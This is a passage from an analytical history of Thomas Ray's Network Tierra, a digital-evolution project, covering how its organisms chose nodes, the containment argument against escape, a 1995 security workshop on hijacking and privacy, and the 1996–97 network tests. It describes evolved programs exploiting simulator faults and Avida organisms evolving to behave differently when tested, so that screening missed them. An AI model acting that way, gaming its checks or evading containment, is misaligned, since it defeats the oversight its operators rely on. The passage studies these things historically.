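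Sleeping nodes were a worse trap. Tierra stopped for ten or twenty minutes, depending on the test, whenever the computer's owner touched the keyboard or mouse. Ray (1998), in *Results*, notes that organisms sent to a sleeping node die because their packets are lost. From December 1996, if a node failed to answer three requests from another, the requesting node treated it as asleep and set its recorded speed to zero. At 9,900 instructions per second this took three to five minutes, during which the record still showed the old speed.

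### The rule of choice

The ancestor prefers the node with the highest ratio of speed to number of organisms. This ratio is the average number of instructions per second available to each organism. Ray's variable for the number of organisms, NumCells, counts each organism once, regardless of how many cells it has.

Take three imagined nodes, with figures borrowed from the project's logs:

| Node | Instructions per second | Organisms | Instructions per second per organism |
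|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,900 | 237 | 41.8 |
| B | 664 | 10 | 66.4 |
| C | 8,264 | 71 | 116.4 |

The daughter goes to C, where it should get almost three times as much processor time as at A. A is the fastest node, but it would give the daughter the least processor time because so many organisms share it. Even B, which runs at one fifteenth of A's speed, would give it more.

The rule doesn't account for other mothers reading the same figures. If 54 daughters arrive at C, its ratio drops to 8,264/125 = 66.1, slightly below B's. Mothers on other nodes will keep choosing C until their own nodes receive new figures. Ray hoped that such crowding would lead to social behaviour, but he didn't write any into the ancestor.

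### A knockout among eight nodes

The sensing gene begins with one cell and splits three times to make eight. Each cell reads the record of a different node into its own 64-byte block of the data area. The cells then compare the records in pairs. If the right-hand record has the higher ratio, it replaces the left-hand one; otherwise nothing changes. With the three nodes above and five invented ones, the blocks would look like this:

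| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records read | 42 | 66 | 116 | 0 | 30 | 88 | 51 | 20 |
| After round 1 | 66 | – | 116 | – | 88 | – | 51 | – |
| After round 2 | 116 | – | – | – | 88 | – | – | – |
| After round 3 | 116 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

A dash marks an eliminated block. Four cells halt before the first round, two before the second and one before the third. The best record always ends up in block 0, where the reproductive cell looks for an address. To move a record, the cell that makes the comparison calls the copying gene and splits into eight cells, seven of which halt when they have finished.

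One knockout takes about 510 instructions, so the tissue can complete two before the first daughter is ready. In the second knockout, block 0 keeps the winner of the first, and only the other seven cells read new records. The mother has therefore compared fifteen nodes by the time her first daughter is born, on a network that had about 150 at its largest.

Keeping the winner in block 0 saves work, but it seems the record can go out of date, because it is a private copy and Ray's description includes no step that refreshes it. A mother who once found an excellent node could keep sending daughters there after it had filled up, until she read a record with a higher ratio.

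Ray chose eight sensory cells because the 1996 ancestor had only one and compared nodes one after another. He suspected that it compared too few in its lifetime, since simpler organisms that picked nodes at random were beating it. But natural selection kept eliminating the larger tissue until the programmers fixed bugs in the sensory software in late 1997.

### The node list and faulty addresses

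When Tierra starts on a computer, it builds its list of nodes from a file of their internet addresses. It adds any node that sends it a message and removes any node that has been silent for 24 hours, on the assumption that the node has left the network.

Charrel noticed that, in her version of this scheme, a new node with an empty file had no addresses to contact, and no other node had its address. Its owner had to type in a few addresses first.

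Each processor also starts at a random entry in the list, moves forward one entry with each record it reads, and returns to the top after the last. As a result, different organisms get different samples of the network.

An organism could die before a reply reached it, and another could by then occupy the same place in memory. Charrel's version gave each newborn organism a random number as part of its address, so that Tierra could detect a reply meant for the previous occupant.

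Mutations could leave a number in an organism's register that wasn't the address of any node. Tierra would then replace it with the nearest address on the list. As Ray (1997), in *Network Instructions*, explains, "nearest" means the smallest Hamming distance, which is the number of bits that differ. Real addresses had 32 bits, but eight are enough to show the method. Suppose the register holds 10110110 and the list contains three nodes:

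| Address on the list | Bits that differ from 10110110 |
|---|---|
| 10110010 | 1 |
| 10011100 | 3 |
| 01100111 | 4 |

The daughter goes to 10110010.

This rule matches any number to the nearest address on the list, so a random change to an address still produces something usable, as a random change to code did with Tierra's small instruction set. An organism can also migrate without sensing anything, since any number will take it to some node. The nodes aren't quite equally likely to be chosen, though, because an address unlike the others on the list tends to be the nearest match for more numbers than an address in a cluster of similar ones.

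### Where variation came from

Bit flips caused mutations in the original Tierra. Its instructions were five-bit numbers, so flipping one bit could turn an instruction into only five of the other 31. Which five depended on how Ray had numbered the instructions, and he didn't know what numbering would be best for evolution. He later added another kind of mutation, which replaces an instruction with one chosen at random from the whole set.

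Tierra also makes errors, called flaws, in carrying out instructions. A sum may be one too high or too low, or a number may go into the register next to the right one. A flaw doesn't change the organism's own code, so its descendants don't inherit the flaw. But if a flaw makes a processor skip or repeat an instruction while copying the code, the daughter's code is different, and the daughter passes the difference on.

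For the network version, Ray added operators that change larger pieces of a daughter's genome. Insertion puts a stretch of code from another organism, the "mate", into the daughter's genome at a random point. Deletion removes up to half of the daughter's genome. Crossover combines part of its genome with part of the mate's. Some versions can cut the code between any two instructions, while others cut only at the boundaries of longer segments.

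Ray was imitating John Koza, who evolved computer programs, and Karl Sims, who evolved images. Both represented programs as trees and swapped whole branches between trees, which could move a working piece of code intact. But loops and shared procedures were awkward to express in their tree-based language, while machine code like Tierra's had both. Ray wanted to combine the advantages of the two approaches.

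Ray acknowledged that the new operators were a change of principle. Organisms in the original Tierra had sometimes exchanged code by accident, but now the system imposed the exchange on them, whether or not they had evolved a way to do it themselves. Ray said he was willing to try anything that might increase complexity. If it worked, he expected imposing the operators to look like "a fairly trivial sin" compared with how much the organisms would be doing for themselves.

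Because organisms now contained data as well as a genome, Tierra also had to identify the genome for the operators. It recorded the first and last places where the mother had written in the daughter, and treated everything between them as genome. Ray pointed out that this would fail if an organism evolved to mix code with data.

He acknowledged that there was no theory of evolvability, roughly how readily random changes lead to useful new forms, and described his own choices as based on "intuition not science".

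Ray had evidence that the instruction set mattered. Thearling and Ray's organisms gained processors only with the four extra instructions, and when Ray compared four instruction sets in separate work, two produced a lot of evolution and two produced little. But researchers could use such experiments only to rank sets they had already built, not to learn why one was better or how to design the next. Ray planned to choose the organism for the larger network experiment in the same way, by inviting anyone to submit an ancestor and keeping whichever proved most evolvable.

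## Confinement in a virtual machine and the dispute over escape

Levy reports that Ray originally planned to run his organisms on an isolated personal computer labelled "containment facility", with metal bars over the disk drive and serial port. The organisms would have been native code in the computer's memory, so anyone who copied one off the computer could have run it on another machine of the same type.

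Levy doubts that the virtual machine would have been enough to contain Ray's organisms. Through carelessness or sabotage, one could have reached a shared computer on the Delaware campus, and from there the international networks. The Internet Worm had disrupted those networks only eleven months before Ray visited Los Alamos in October 1989, and the worm didn't evolve. Natural selection would have favoured the organisms that were hardest to remove, much as DDT favoured resistant insects.

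Two of the researchers Ray met on that visit, Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, suggested a different barrier. Alan Turing had shown that any digital computer can imitate any other, so Ray could invent a computer, imitate it in software and write his organisms in its language. Someone might still carry an organism away, but it wouldn't run outside the imitated computer.

Ray tells the story differently in his 1993 essay, where the group objects that ordinary machine code is too brittle to survive mutation, and he doesn't mention escape. But Levy reports the warning about brittleness too, and Ray had already put safety first among three reasons for using a virtual computer in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). The "most urgent" reason was the danger of evolving viruses or worms. The second was that organisms written for a real machine would become obsolete with it, and the third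 was brittleness.

Ray saw that the third reason might make the other two moot. If real machine code can't evolve, it can't evolve into a worm. With a virtual computer, he didn't have to find out whether real machine code could evolve, because he could design a language that evolved easily and was useless on any other machine.

### The containment argument of 1995

On a single laptop, this was enough to settle the matter for most people. A network raised it again, because the organisms would now be travelling between other people's machines. Ray answered in *Containment* (1995), the closing section of his proposal for the reserve. His argument has five steps:

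1. Nobody has built a processor that executes Tierra's instructions. On a real machine an organism is just data, no more likely to run than a Macintosh program on an IBM PC.
2. An organism can't use the real network directly. When it executes a network instruction, the Tierra program interprets the instruction and sends the message.
3. The Tierra program doesn't evolve. Mutations change the organisms and leave the software that interprets them alone.
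4. Tierra programs open connections only to each other, so organisms can neither sense nor reach any other machine.
5. Hard limits on how much each organism can send stop mutants from flooding the network. If traffic is still too heavy, Tierra can charge organisms for network access, so that they evolve to use less of it.

The first four steps describe how the system works, but the fifth is a promise. Ray said he didn't yet know how much traffic the organisms would generate, and traffic caused trouble with the host networks in the later tests.

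The first step of the argument holds only while Tierra's computer is simulated rather than built. Ray's 1993 essay compares his method with ordinary chip design, in which engineers simulate a processor before making it in silicon. The organisms would have been native code on a Tierran chip, but nobody had a reason to make one, so this gap in the argument is small.

Later details of the software both support and weaken the fourth step. Tierra matched every destination to an address on its list of nodes, so no mutation could send a daughter to a machine outside the list. However, Tierra added to the list any machine that sent it a message, so the reserve's boundary held only if no outside machine sent one.

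Ray also overstated how little the organisms could sense. Through TPing, they could read the real machines' speed, clocks and type of operating system. This gave them no way to act on those machines, but information about the owners' machines was circulating in the reserve.

### The comparison with mail

Ray compared Tierra to a mail program. Both are installed on many machines and carry messages from sources that nobody controls. He wrote that humans are sometimes malicious, but that the messages they send by mail cause no problems on the net "because they are just data". He expected the same of messages from wild organisms.

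This was already doubtful when he wrote it, because a flawed program can execute a message that it should treat only as data. The Internet Worm had entered some computers through the standard Unix mail program, which had a debugging feature that accepted commands where it should have accepted only an address. The worm also attacked another network program by sending it more text than it had room for, and the machine then executed part of the text as instructions. Spafford's account of the incident describes both methods.

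Later mail worms are a better test of the comparison, and Melissa, which spread in March 1999, is the one most like Tierra. It was a macro that Microsoft Word interpreted, just as the Tierra program interprets an organism, so the processor never executed it directly. When someone opened the infected document, the macro had the mail program send copies to the first fifty entries in that person's address book. ILOVEYOU spread in a similar way in May 2000, using a script attached to a supposed love letter.

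Word's macro language included instructions for controlling other programs, and the Melissa virus used them as Microsoft had designed them, without exploiting an error in the interpreter. Running code in an interpreter is therefore not enough to confine it. Confinement also depends on what the interpreter lets the code do.

Tierra would provide organisms with few services. It gave them memory and processor time, and it would send a genome or a request for information to another node. None of the instructions Ray describes opens a file, starts another program or looks up an address outside the reserve. These limits seem a much better reason to be confident that organisms would stay confined than the one Ray gave, that organisms are data like mail.

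Mail also differs from Tierra in that a person can decide not to open a letter or an attachment. A Tierra node's purpose was to run organisms, so it automatically executed every one that arrived.

### Shimomura and the Tierra workshop

In the proposal, Ray announced that the workstation maker Sun Microsystems had hired an independent expert to review the project's security. The expert, Tsutomu Shimomura of the San Diego Supercomputer Center, had become famous for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick. He met the Tierra developers at a workshop, which Ray described in *1995 Tierra Workshop Report*. They met no later than 1 August 1995, the date on the report. Shimomura doesn't appear to have published a review of his own.

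Shimomura's views are therefore known mainly through Ray. In *Who*, the report's list of participants, Ray writes that eleven people attended and that eight of them commented on his draft. The eight do not include Shimomura or Julia Menapace, who came with him and was the only other person listed under security. This doesn't mean they disagreed with the report, but the only record of their agreement is Ray's account.

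Shimomura knew Tierra in general terms and not in detail. He began by separating three levels of security:

- The policy: what the system should allow and what it should prevent.
- The design and code: what its makers believe it does.
- Testing and assurance: what it really does.

The third level is necessary because it can be very hard to prove that a system does what its makers think it does.

Ray had prepared for a test at that level. Ray (1995) explains in *A network experiment* that he asked institutions around the world for computers so that Shimomura would have a running network to experiment on. Seven institutions offered a total of 130 machines, more than Ray used. Shimomura chose not to run any experiments during the workshop, and the security discussion stayed at the first two levels. Setting up the network still gave the developers useful practice.

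### Hijacking the reserve

Shimomura thought that Tierra raised two security issues beyond those that affect any network software. The first was that outsiders might want to use it for their own calculations. Tierra was a general-purpose computer, and a version spread over thousands of machines might become the largest in the world.

The participants compared hijacking the reserve to misusing a rainforest. In the worst case, a hijacker would destroy the ecology that the reserve existed to protect, which would be like cutting down the forest to plant bananas. The hijacker's calculation might also be objectionable in itself. Using the reserve to break codes would be like planting cocaine, since many computer owners would object to donating processor time for that.

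Shimomura imagined a hacker designing an organism that outcompeted the wild ones while also doing the hacker's calculation. Ray replied that domesticated organisms don't survive in the wild, just as bananas die when planted in a rainforest. He argued that an organism with a calculation to carry out would copy itself more slowly than one without, so selection would remove either the organism or the calculation.

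Suppose, for illustration, that the calculation makes each copy take 5% longer. While the wild organisms doubled 100 times, the organisms doing the calculation could double only about 95 times. If the two groups began with equal numbers, the wild organisms would then outnumber the others by about 27 to 1. One node in the 1996 tests went through 3,947 generations in 660 million instructions, so at its top recorded speed, a hundred generations would have taken about half an hour. The calculation would disappear even sooner if mutants dropped it.

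Some people at the workshop disagreed. They thought a talented programmer might write an organism that could survive for as long as the calculation took. They expected this to be difficult but pointed out that people would enjoy trying.

Ray himself suggested that a hijacker could avoid the problem by setting up fake nodes and using them to flood the reserve with the burdened organisms, replacing them as fast as selection removed them. The participants all agreed that flooding could subvert the reserve, although some felt that it would be very difficult and might still not get the calculation done. They wanted tools that would detect a flood, but thought it would probably be impossible to detect someone introducing a few organisms, except perhaps by noticing the messages that collected the results.

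Ray (1996), in *Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert Tierra*, describes a subsequent attempt by Askenazi, a member of the developers' circle. Askenazi rejected flooding as inelegant and worked on Shimomura's original idea. He wrote very fast replicators meant to drive out the wild organisms and then kill themselves, leaving empty soups for slower organisms that carried his application. But the suicidal behaviour evolved away before the plan could finish, as one would expect, because a mutant that failed to kill itself would go on reproducing in a soup with no competitors.

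Askenazi's failure is only weak evidence for Ray's position. Askenazi was one person, Ray gives no figures, and the report describes the strategy as unsuccessful "so far". Askenazi also left out the attack that everyone at the workshop had thought would work.

Ray's containment argument assumed that messages would pass only between Tierra installations, and that these would behave as he had written them. A fake node is a machine that exchanges messages with Tierra installations but does not run a faithful copy of the program. Once the workshop had accepted that hijackers could set up such nodes, it could no longer assume that only evolution was producing the messages a node received.

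### What the organisms' senses revealed about users

The second issue was privacy. Tierra ran on leftover processor time, so the speed that TPing reported to other nodes showed how busy an owner's machine was. Shimomura pointed out that someone might use this information to infer when people were at their computers.

Later changes to the software made it easier to tell from the recorded speed whether someone had recently used a machine. From December 1996, Tierra slept after any touch of the keyboard or mouse, so a recorded speed of zero often meant that someone had used the machine within the last twenty minutes.

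Ray's own analysis of the December test showed that the inference worked. One node collected speeds from all the others for 48 hours, and Ray plotted the results for six machines. He could tell from the curves that one machine seemed to be unused and that another had sustained keyboard or mouse activity for most of the period. Ray was studying the organisms' energy supply, but a burglar could have used the same graphs to judge whether someone was at a machine.

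The workshop participants decided that what counts as secure depends on what users find acceptable. They therefore wanted Tierra's documentation to explain the hijacking and the privacy risk, so that owners could decide for themselves. They saw no need to explain the general security problems of network software, although they wanted Tierra to be as secure as a typical internet program.

### Why the workshop dismissed escape

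Most people who worried about Network Tierra feared that the organisms would escape and run wild on the internet. The workshop participants considered this a science-fiction scenario and agreed unanimously that it wasn't a security issue, because the virtual machines securely confined the organisms.

In Shimomura's terms, this was an answer at the second level, because it described what the designers believed the system did. It is convincing on the question of whether an organism can evolve, by ordinary mutation in Tierra's language, into a program that spreads through the internet without Tierra. A daughter that ended up in a file on an ordinary computer would stay there as a meaningless string of bytes. However capable organisms became in the soup, they would have no instructions for acting outside it.

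The interpreter is the weak point in the containment argument because it enforces every boundary. It controls where an organism can write, which instructions it can execute, where its messages go and how many it can send. If any of these checks is faulty, only the operating system of the owner's computer is left to contain the organism, because Tierra has no second layer of protection. Every node runs much the same program, so a fault on one is probably present on many.

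In the software's manual, *Tierra Simulator V5.0*, Ray (1998) calls the program a "research grade implementation" that was developing very quickly and "may not be completely bug free". The licence disclaims responsibility for the consequences of using the program, "no matter how awful", but other free software used the same stock wording, so the disclaimer is little evidence about Tierra in particular.

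The interpreter didn't evolve, but the manual shows that people kept rewriting it, which also qualifies the third step of the containment argument. Ray and his colleagues replaced all the code for the virtual processor in August 1991, added three instruction sets a year later, and rewrote the part that decodes instructions in early 1994. The network version added more instructions. Each change could introduce a fault that earlier tests could not have found.

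Several versions also needed checking, because the developers were adapting Tierra to Unix, DOS, Macintosh and Amiga computers. Anyone could distribute a modified copy, provided they documented the changes and told Ray.

### A crash is not an escape

Early tests of the network version gave evidence of how the interpreter behaved in practice. In May 1996, Ray ran the new ancestor on four nodes for five days with mutation switched off. The organisms couldn't sense the network properly, but the system kept running. On 27 May, he started another test with mutation on, and it quickly crashed with segmentation violations.

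A segmentation violation occurs when a program tries to use memory that the operating system hasn't given it, and the operating system stops the program. In this case, faults in several new, untested instructions caused the problem. The ancestor used only some of the instruction set, but mutants used all of it. The programmers took about two weeks to fix the faults.

The organisms did not escape, because they existed only inside the running Tierra program and vanished when it crashed. Nothing they had written ran elsewhere, and the operating system worked as a second barrier.

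But the crash does count against the assumption of a faultless interpreter. Random changes to organisms had made the interpreter do something its programmers never intended, through the same broad kind of error that let the Internet Worm break in by sending too much text. The crash at least meant that somebody noticed. An operating system usually detects a program reaching outside its own memory, but not one that damages its own records by mistake. A fault of the second kind could have let an organism alter the reaper's queue, for example, without causing a crash.

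Programmers now look for such faults deliberately by feeding software large amounts of random input, a technique called fuzzing. An evolving population has a similar effect continuously. At 9,900 instructions per second, a single node executes about 855 million instructions a day, and 150 such nodes would execute about 128 billion, many in combinations nobody had thought to try. This is an excellent way to find errors, but in a public reserve the testing would take place on the owners' computers.

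An escape would take much more than one error. An organism would have to write outside the soup, and what it wrote would have to be working instructions for the real processor. The processor would then have to execute those instructions, and they would have to copy themselves to a machine that wasn't running Tierra.

The brittleness of real machine code worried the Los Alamos group, but here it helps prevent escape. Almost no random string of such code does anything useful, let alone copies itself across a network. Researchers have since evolved programs in native code, so brittleness isn't an absolute barrier, but selection would give little help in overcoming it. Selection can build something complicated only if the intermediate steps leave more copies. Writing a few stray bytes outside the soup doesn't leave more copies, and an organism that crashes its node dies along with all its relatives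 there.

### What evolution does with faults that pay

Selection can favor organisms that exploit a fault when doing so leaves more copies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020) collects cases reported by researchers across the field, including some in which evolution exploited errors in the simulator. One experiment used evolution to search for a way to brake aircraft gently as they landed. It produced solutions that applied a force too large for the simulator to store, which the simulator then recorded as zero. These solutions received perfect scores, although the force would have wrecked the aircraft.

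Another case is relevant to Ray's claim that organisms are harmless because they are data. Students wrote programs to play a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, and one of the players was evolved. It won many games by making moves very far away. Its opponents tried to represent a board large enough to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. The move was a legal pair of numbers, but the receiving programs failed because their authors hadn't expected numbers that large.

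Charles Ofria, an Avida developer who had attended the Tierra workshop, ran an experiment in which he wanted to stop Avida organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutant appeared, the system measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and killed it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds levelled off and then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they encountered those inputs. When he made the inputs random, organisms evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck.

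Mutants that happened to behave differently in the test survived and the others didn't, though none of these organisms understood that it was in a test. For a reserve, this means screening organisms before letting them migrate would be an unreliable safeguard, because it would select for whatever the screening missed.

Lehman and colleagues chose their cases because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such cases occur. In these three, the evolved programs stayed within the software that ran them. The cases are evidence that evolution would find an error in Tierra's interpreter if the error gave organisms more memory or processor time, but they are much weaker evidence that it would find a way out, because the steps toward escape bring no reward until the last one.

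A programmer doesn't need a reward at every step. One who found a suitable fault in the interpreter could work out the whole sequence of steps in advance and put it into an organism, which the reserve would then carry from node to node. The workshop participants imagined a hostile programmer who wanted to borrow the virtual machine, but their reason for dismissing escape covered only organisms that stayed inside it. Protection against someone trying to break the interpreter fell under the general security of network software, where their standard was that of a typical internet program, the kind of program through which the Internet Worm had got into thousands of computers.

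## What the tests of 1996 and 1997 showed

Ray's group tested the network version of Tierra for about eighteen months, first on four machines at ATR, the Kyoto laboratory that employed him, and then on up to 156 machines in Japan, the United States and Europe. The project's first milestone was for organisms with two types of cell, one for reproducing and one for sensing the network, to keep both types under free natural selection. The second was for evolution to produce a third type.

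Ray mentions hundreds of tests, many of which served mainly to find bugs. These were the main ones:

| Date | Nodes | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1996 | 4 | 5 days | Mutation off; organisms could read only one node's record |
| 27 May 1996 | 4 | Brief | Mutation on; software crashed |
| Mid-June 1996 | Local network | – | Over 90% of migrants lost; migration evolved away |
| 21–27 June 1996 | 4 | 1 week | No lasting change in size |
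| From 2 July 1996 | 4 | Almost 2 billion instructions | Organisms shrank from 640 bytes to 256 |
| November 1996 | About 140 | 4 days | Sensing degenerated, then vanished |
| December 1996 | About 140 | A few days | Random dispersal beat sensing |
| January to 14 February 1997 | About 140 | Almost continuous | Sensing lost again; complaint about network congestion |
| To 19 May 1997 | 156 | – | Speed test of a network protocol |
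| End of August 1997 | Full network | – | Too much traffic between sites |
| From 3 November 1997 | 60, all at ATR | Prolonged | Sensing survived |
| From 11 November 1997 | – | Observed after 1 day | A key gene had duplicated |

### How migration evolved away

Once the programmers had fixed the faults behind the crash of 27 May, organisms could mutate and migrate, but migrating usually killed them. Even on a local network, more than 90% of migrants never reached their destination. An organism gained one descendant by keeping its offspring on its own node, but on average less than a tenth of one by sending it away. The organisms soon evolved to reproduce only on their own nodes.

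Ray blamed most of the losses on overflowing buffers. Tierra checked for messages only between organisms' turns and read one each time. Because the new ancestor was longer and ran several processors, a turn could now last 3,200 instructions, compared with 80 in the original Tierra, and messages piled up in the meantime.

The software also used four bytes to send each one-byte instruction, so the 640-byte ancestor became a message of 2,616 bytes. Some routes couldn't carry a UDP message of more than about 1,500 bytes, so the ancestor could travel between machines in the laboratory but not across the Pacific.

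Joseph Hart, who worked with Ray at ATR, first tried switching to TCP, but the system became extremely slow. By October 1996 he had returned to UDP, packed the genomes properly, split large ones into several messages, and made Tierra store each message as it arrived. These changes largely solved the problem.

Manor Askenazi suggested killing everything on a node from time to time, so that only immigrants could repopulate it. Ray called this the apocalypse and had it working by 21 June. A lineage that never migrated would die out at the next apocalypse on its node, however fast it copied itself. This would have favoured migrants even on identical, idle machines, so the migration in later tests is weak evidence for Ray's idea that uneven processor time would encourage movement.

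Migration also created nodes where no organisms were born. The organisms there accumulated mutations until they stopped working, and no newborns replaced them, so a node could look crowded when few of its organisms still functioned. Ray made Tierra kill any organism that went too long without reproducing.

The organisms hardly seemed to evolve. In the week-long June test, those on the four nodes went through between 2,579 and 5,159 generations, but organisms of the ancestor's size dominated throughout. Ray concluded that the instruction set probably had very low evolvability. In July he changed the conditions to favour small organisms, and the typical size fell to 512 bytes and later to 256.

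A detail of the ancestor's copying procedure may have caused part of the trouble. Four cells each copied four instructions at a time, so changes of size worked most easily in steps of sixteen. When Ray rewrote the ancestor to copy single instructions, the population soon contained organisms of 346, 90, 88 and many other sizes. Two instructions were at least partly responsible for a problem that Ray had been ready to blame on the whole language.

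### Why the organisms lost their senses

The November 1996 test was the first in which the whole system worked. The ancestor organism had one sensory cell and two copying cells. An organism Ray sampled midway through the test still had both cell types, but now had eight copying cells. Its sensory cell no longer compared nodes and instead sent the daughter to the next address on the list.

By the end of the four days, another sampled organism had sixteen copying cells and no sensory cell. It left its daughter at home and moved to the node whose address was closest to zero, always the same one. Ray doubted that this was the most common strategy, because the apocalypse should have eliminated it. If all organisms had behaved this way, every other node would have stayed empty after its first apocalypse.

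The rules of the test put organisms with sensory cells at a disadvantage. Ray allowed each organism sixteen cells, and the number of copying cells was normally a power of two. An organism with even one sensory cell could therefore have only eight copying cells, while one with none could have sixteen. Sensing would have had to be very useful to make up for the lost copying cells.

The sensory information in the November test wasn't valuable because it was unreliable. Ray found several bugs in the sensory software after that test and fixed them for the December test, which used about 140 machines at seven institutions. These were ATR and Aizu University in Japan, the Santa Fe Institute and the University of Delaware in the United States, and Sussex University, the Free University of Brussels and the Swiss Federal Institute in Lausanne in Europe.

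Ray collected 504,589 speed readings during the December test, and 188,594 of them (37%) were zero. A zero was supposed to mean that a node was asleep, though some may have come from lost messages. If the readings were roughly right, more than a third of organisms that chose a node at random would have gone to a sleeping one and died. An organism that could avoid sleeping nodes should have had a large advantage.

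Random dispersal still prevailed. Early in the December test, organisms again stopped comparing nodes and instead stepped through the list. Later they lost the sensory cell and used Tierra's random number generator to pick an address. Ray reported in January 1997 that in the third test, held that month, the ancestor's descendants again ended up with a single cell type.

Ray thought the nodes' speeds might be too unpredictable for organisms to exploit. Some machines had long busy or idle periods that an organism could in principle have used, but others stopped and started so often that a record of their speed was soon useless. The organisms still lost their sensory tissue when the ancestor began with eight sensory cells instead of one.

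### The bug that blinded the organisms

Around the end of October 1997, Hart found another explanation, a bug that made every processor start at the top of the list of nodes instead of at a random place. All the organisms therefore compared roughly the same fifteen nodes, even when the network had 150. Ray wrote that they were "blind to about 90% of the net".

Organisms that used their senses would all have sent their daughters to the best of those few nodes, while organisms that chose at random could reach the whole network, so it made sense that selection removed the sensory cells. The earlier failures are therefore weak evidence about whether working senses would have helped. It is unclear how many tests this bug affected, since the software had other sensory bugs at different times.

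Ray (1998), in *Non-functional Sensory System*, describes how far organisms evolved without useful senses. One organism had no sensory genes and 256 copying cells, the maximum for that run. Its genome had grown to 4,352 bytes, of which its cells executed only 125. The cells copied the genome in 202 steps, whereas the ancestor's two copying cells needed 1,030 steps to copy a 320-byte genome.

The organism then broke down in what Ray called programmed senescence. Its 256 cells ended up seventeen bytes apart along the genome, each executing whatever instruction it had landed on. One landed on *divide*, which released the daughter on the same node. Two steps later, another sent the mother to a roughly random node, where it started again as a single cell. This method of reproduction met the two demands of the test, which were to copy quickly and to spread before the next apocalypse.

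Hart's repair allowed the sensory tissue to survive prolonged evolution for the first time, in a run that the group started on sixty machines at ATR on 3 November 1997. According to *Functional Sensory System*, the tissue remained intact indefinitely. The organisms no longer expanded to 256 copying cells. Both tissues stayed at between 4 and 32 cells and changed in size relative to each other.

The project had met its first milestone. Ray's *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation* reported results from before and after the repair. Comparing them suggests that sensing, when it works, can provide a large enough benefit to justify the extra code and cells. But the programmers had fixed more than one bug, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause. The first successful run was also confined to one laboratory, so it couldn't test whether organisms would follow the night around the planet.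 The ancestor had no code for exploiting daily cycles in any case.

### Duplicated genes and a third cell type

In a second run, begun on 11 November, the gene that made one cell develop into a tissue duplicated within a day. The reproductive tissue used one copy and the sensory tissue used the other. Biologists regard gene duplication as a major source of complexity in genomes, because one copy can keep doing the original job while the other changes. The two copies were still identical, and Ray warned that the duplication might not lead to greater complexity, because evolution could delete one copy as soon as the next day or the copies might never diverge.

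*Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*, a press article that Ray kept on his website, reports three duplications and says that each pair of copies had begun to differ slightly. It describes the overall increases in complexity as modest.

Ray and Hart (1999), in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, reported that the ancestor's descendants had evolved various methods of finding processor time on the network. They had published a paper with the same title in the 1998 proceedings of the Artificial Life VI conference. They called the work a "descriptive natural history", and it was closer to that than to a controlled experiment.

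The second milestone took until 2000. In his paper on tissue differentiation, Ray reported that the sensory cells had split into two groups with different functions, raising the number of cell types from two to three. Some new tissues arose when a gene duplicated and its copies took on different functions, as biologists would have expected.

Ray cautiously called the result a "first indication" that Network Tierra could produce the kind of increase he associated with the Cambrian explosion. One additional cell type, in a tissue that Ray had designed, is far short of the explosion he had hoped for. The project arguably met its second milestone by a narrow margin.

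It is less clear that differentiation required a network. In *Evolution of Differentiated Expression Patterns in Digital Organisms*, Ofria, Adami and colleagues interpreted Ray's results as showing that differentiation lasted only when moving between nodes benefited the organisms. They then looked for differentiation in Avida, where the organisms had no network to explore.

The organisms' ancestor used a single thread but could evolve a second. In each of three environments, 200 populations of 3,600 organisms evolved for about 9,000 generations. The simplest environment rewarded only fast copying. The second also gave organisms extra processor time for carrying out any of twelve logical operations, and the third for any of eighty. Organisms quickly began using a second thread in all three environments, but the work of the two threads differed more in the more complex ones.

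The share of the genome that the two threads executed differently averaged about half in every environment and didn't separate the environments clearly, but the other measures did. With 200 trials per environment, this is stronger evidence about differentiation than a handful of runs on the internet could provide. However, Ofria and colleagues chose which operations to reward, while Ray wanted a world in which nobody had to. Their experiment suggests that a network was probably not the only way to make the environment complex enough.

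### The users who wanted Tierra removed

During the November 1996 test, two users wrote to ask the group to remove Tierra from their machines. The program was supposed to run unnoticed. It ran at the lowest priority the operating system offered, and the group had never noticed a slowdown on its own machines. Ray suspected that the users had been looking at load meters, which would have shown the processor constantly at full capacity.

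That explanation is plausible, since Tierra was designed to use all spare processor time. But other low-priority programs can use that time too, as the group found at ATR in May 1997. Eight of its twenty-nine machines showed regular peaks in Tierra's speed, about 65 minutes apart. The peaks came from a calculation that another ATR researcher, Erik McDermott, was running across the network at the same low priority. Tierra and the calculation shared each processor about equally, so Tierra's speed roughly doubled whenever the calculation paused to wait for its slowest machine.

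Ray recorded this as a puzzle about Tierra's speed, but the same figures imply that Tierra was taking about half the processor time McDermott could otherwise have had on those machines. Running Tierra at low priority protected people typing at the keyboard, but not colleagues who had also set their programs to run in the background.

After the two requests, Ray's group took steps to make Tierra "more stealthy". The program now slept for twenty minutes whenever someone touched the keyboard or mouse. The group also stopped keeping a remote login session open for each Tierra process. Instead, someone logged in, started the program in the background and logged off. This also helped technically, because the long-distance sessions at three sites had periodically dropped and probably disconnected Tierra.

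Sleeping reduced the program's burden on users, while logging off mostly made it less conspicuous. Starting Tierra remotely also differed from Ray's description of the reserve, in which an owner chooses to download and install the program. Institutions had offered the machines, but the people using them hadn't necessarily agreed to the tests.

### The packet storms of February 1997

Near-continuous testing on about 140 machines ended on 14 February 1997, when someone complained that Tierra was causing packet storms, bursts of messages that congested the network. The group went back to testing inside ATR and looked for the source of the storms.

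Mutants were already known to be capable of sending too many requests for information about other nodes. The 1996 ancestor checked whether a record was too old by halving the record's age several times, discarding any remainder. It accepted the record only if the result was zero.

Suppose the organism halved a record's age five times, rounding down, and accepted the record if the result was 0. A record 31 seconds old would give 15, 7, 3, 1 and finally 0, so the organism would accept it. If a mutation removed one halving, the same record would give 1, and the organism would reject any record more than 15 seconds old. Without any halvings, it would accept only records from the current second. Mutants like these increased the number of requests by two or three orders of magnitude early in evolution. The number fell again only because the organisms were ceasing to migrate.

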